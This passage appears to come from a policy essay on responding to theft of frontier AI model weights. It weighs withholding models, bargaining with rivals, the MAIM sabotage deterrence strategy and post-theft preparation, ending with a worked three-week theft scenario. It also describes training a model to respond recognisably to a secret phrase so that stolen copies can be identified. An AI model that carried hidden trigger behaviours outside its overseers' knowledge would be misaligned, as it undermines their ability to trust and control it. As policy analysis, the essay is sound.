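A developer can decide not to train a model it cannot protect, or delete one it has already trained, as Anthropic promised in 2025 to do in some cases. A thief then has nothing to steal, but the plan can no longer rely on the favoured actor being ahead.

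If the leader alone holds back from building a model, its rival will probably build a comparable one about six months after the leader would have, going by the present gap, or later if the rival depends on copying the leader. If the leader had built the model, a theft would have given it to the rival in about a month. Holding back therefore delays the rival by roughly five months, after which the rival has the model and the leader does not. That defeats a plan that relies on a democratic lead, though it slightly helps anyone who mainly wants more time before such a model exists.

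Deleting a finished model protects less than not training it, because a spy could still steal the code, data and methods. Banerjee points out that weights normally reveal a model's design but little else about how a company made it. If the company trained the model on its own internal documents, however, a thief could ask the model for the company's methods. A smaller step that can help is to keep such documents out of training, though the company's researchers would get a less useful assistant.

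Stopping works much better if rivals stop too. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, suggests that governments set their red lines early. They could prevent advanced AI from being built at all by restricting the making of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one data centre. A factory is much easier to watch than a model's abilities, and a model that nobody trains cannot leak. These restrictions would delay some of the benefits of AI.

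This version depends on rivals keeping the agreement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations.

### Bargaining early, or sharing what a rival would steal

A leader that expects to lose its margin can negotiate while it still has something to offer. The margin then has to last only until both sides have signed an agreement and begun to check each other's compliance, rather than until the safety work is finished.

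The prospect of theft still lowers what the leader can ask for. Let V be the value to the rival of having the model, p the chance that it could steal the model anyway, and S the cost of trying, including the political price of discovery. A rival that refuses the deal can expect to gain pV − S by stealing, so in return for the model it should accept limits that cost it up to

(1 − p)V + S.

In the earlier illustration, a state that tried four times a year had a 68% chance of getting past SL3 and a 23% chance of getting past SL4. A rival would give up nothing for access to a model it had already stolen. Leaving S aside, it would therefore give up 32% of the model's value for access at SL3 and 77% at SL4. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would more than double what the rival would give up for the same offer.

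The formula leaves out things that a rival cannot steal, such as chips, later models and a credible promise not to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Still, such promises would keep their value after a theft, unlike an offer of the model.

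The leader could also agree to give the rival the weights it would probably steal anyway. It could then require safety methods and inspections in return, which a thief would never agree to. But it could not take the weights back if the rival broke the agreement, and a third country could steal them from either side. If each of the two holders had an independent 20% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one lost them would be 36%.

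Both versions work only if each side can check the other. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect that to be hard. They also warn that American politicians might portray such a deal as giving in to blackmail, which could stop the US from signing one even when it should.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy that does not require anyone to be ahead. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

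MAIM drops the claim that the favoured actor is ahead. It also reverses the claim that rivals cannot take the lead away, because peace now depends on every side being able to do so. Attacks would escalate from hidden interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger could be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without people. They think such sabotage is feasible because leading data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, chip supply chains are fragile, and most laboratories have lax security.

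A comment defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. On this view, a theft might calm a rival that would otherwise do something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing rivals' best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable.

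MAIM conflicts with strong security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and an SL5 data centre might look like one.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them effectively enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. MIRI adds that automated research arrives gradually, so a country could approach the red line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to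 know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also say that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that a vague threat can prevent an attack that everyone would notice, but it is weaker evidence that such a threat can deter research a rival may not be able to see.

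MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, since developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. By the formula for leaked methods, a project that lost 11% of its chips would fall behind by about two weeks. To set it back six months, saboteurs would have to destroy about three-quarters of its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert money into protection and would reveal its intentions.

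Other critics worry about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of answering a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which might deter states from sabotaging an AI project instead of deterring the project itself. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and he fears a hair-trigger stand-off. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes these dangers and that MAIM adds rules to it. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody would believe the threat of sabotage.

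A successful theft weakens the threat further. Training a leading model takes data centres that are hard to hide, but a stolen model may run on 10 to 15 chips, which would fit in a small room. The victim could slow the thief's next training run but could hardly stop the thief from using the copy for hacking.

### Preparing for the day after

Preparation also drops the claim that rivals cannot take the lead away, without offering another source of lead. It aims to limit the harm if rivals do catch up.

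Everything else depends on noticing the theft. Banerjee suggests training a model to react in a recognisable way to a secret phrase. If a stolen copy appeared online, the model's owner could identify it by typing in the phrase. But he thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. The phrase is therefore more likely to catch careless thieves than a foreign intelligence agency. To detect an agency that runs its copy in secret, the victim needs complete records of outgoing data or spies of its own. Mazarr makes intelligence on foreign AI programmes one of the four parts of his strategy, and expects it to become more important than intelligence on rival armies.

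After a theft, the laboratory would tell its government and give the makers of important software early access to the stolen model, so that they could find and fix flaws before the thief exploited them. If the laboratory knew of dangerous behaviour in the model, the government could also warn the thief through an emergency channel. The warning would make both countries safer, because the thief would have the model without the monitoring that the laboratory built around it.

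Officials can practise deciding how to respond to a theft. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants meet under a simulated national security adviser, work out what a new AI crisis means for the United States and recommend a response to the President. A government could run the same exercise with a stolen model as the crisis.

Although this response reduces the danger from hacking, it leaves the government with a smaller lead, and so with less time for safety work and less to bargain with.

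### A theft discovered after three weeks

Suppose a laboratory learns that a rival state copied its best model three weeks ago. The laboratory was six months ahead, the stolen copy was current, and the rival needs a month to get it running. The laboratory would act differently under each response.

| Response | Advice on the day of discovery | What somebody had to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Rest the lead on chips | Tighten controls on chips and rented computing, and keep improving the models | Working export controls and records of where the chips are |
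| Do not build what nobody can protect | Keep the stolen model, but postpone the next one until it is safe from theft | The decision not to train the stolen model. The next model needs a secure site that takes years to build |
| Bargain or share | Offer chips, safety methods or mutual limits, since the model no longer buys anything | Little is essential, but draft terms and ways to check compliance would save months |
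| Threaten sabotage | Warn the rival not to use the copy for automated research, and prepare to disrupt its data centres | Access to the rival's networks and a red line the rival already knows |
| Prepare for the day after | Tell the government at once, start defensive use and call the rival | Complete records, chosen partners, a tested channel and an agreed person in charge |

Deleting the stolen model, which might have helped a month earlier, would now leave the thief as its only owner.

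The laboratory has about a week before the rival can use the copy in bulk, though a rival that wants only a few copies for hacking may already have them running. If a company took the full 15 days Anthropic's framework allows for reporting, it would tell the government 36 days after the theft, when the copy would already be running. A one-day deadline would be much more useful for a theft like this one.

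The responses also conflict with one another. A public announcement helps banks and hospitals prepare, but the rival also learns that the theft has been discovered, which may end any chance to watch what it does with the model. Sabotage would make the rival less willing to talk. A leader that had planned to spend its six-month lead on safety now has about one month, so it must either shorten that work or hope the rival will pause too. Governments control most of the useful options, and a company that has never discussed them with officials would spend much of the week working out whom to contact.

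### Whether preparation deserves more effort than prevention

Several RAND researchers put resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, ahead of winning the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr also centres his strategy on resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, a stolen model does limited harm and defenders have time to adapt. Another RAND paper suggests that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they handle the technology's risks better.

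The argument also applies to theft because this kind of preparation helps however a rival gets a dangerous model, including through its own research. It also takes few resources. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, playbooks for responding to security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness, a score that combines an area's importance, its difficulty and how much others already do about it. A playbook doesn't slow research, whereas isolating a network can.

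One objection to planning for theft is that it concedes too much. Preparation cannot restore the months the leader meant to spend on safety, and a rival that expects an easy theft has less reason to negotiate. A company that treats theft as inevitable may also stop trying to prevent it. Sella Nevo's proposed sprint is based on the opposite view, that two to three years of national effort could bring the highest level of protection within reach. Gekker's experts also left playbooks out of their ten most important priorities.

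Frelinger and Mueller can more easily give up on keeping a lead because their strategy isn't meant to win the race. An author whose plan needs a lead cannot replace preventing theft with preparing for it, but has no reason to skip preparations that take few resources. Prevention and preparation compete only over security measures that slow the leader down.

Whether a leader should slow its research to improve security or prepare for theft depends on how often a state tries to steal from it. In the earlier example, a 20% slowdown for a year was worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by at least 34 percentage points. With 20 attempts a year, and each layer of defence stopping half of the attempts that reach it, moving from SL3 to SL4 falls short of that threshold, because it lowers the chance of theft only from nearly 100% to about 72%. A leader facing that many attempts should therefore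 prepare for theft rather than slow its research for SL4. SL5 would lower the chance to about 8%, which would justify even a 30% slowdown if its eight layers were independent. The case for preparation is therefore strongest when the alternative is a partial improvement such as SL4, and while no laboratory can reach SL5.
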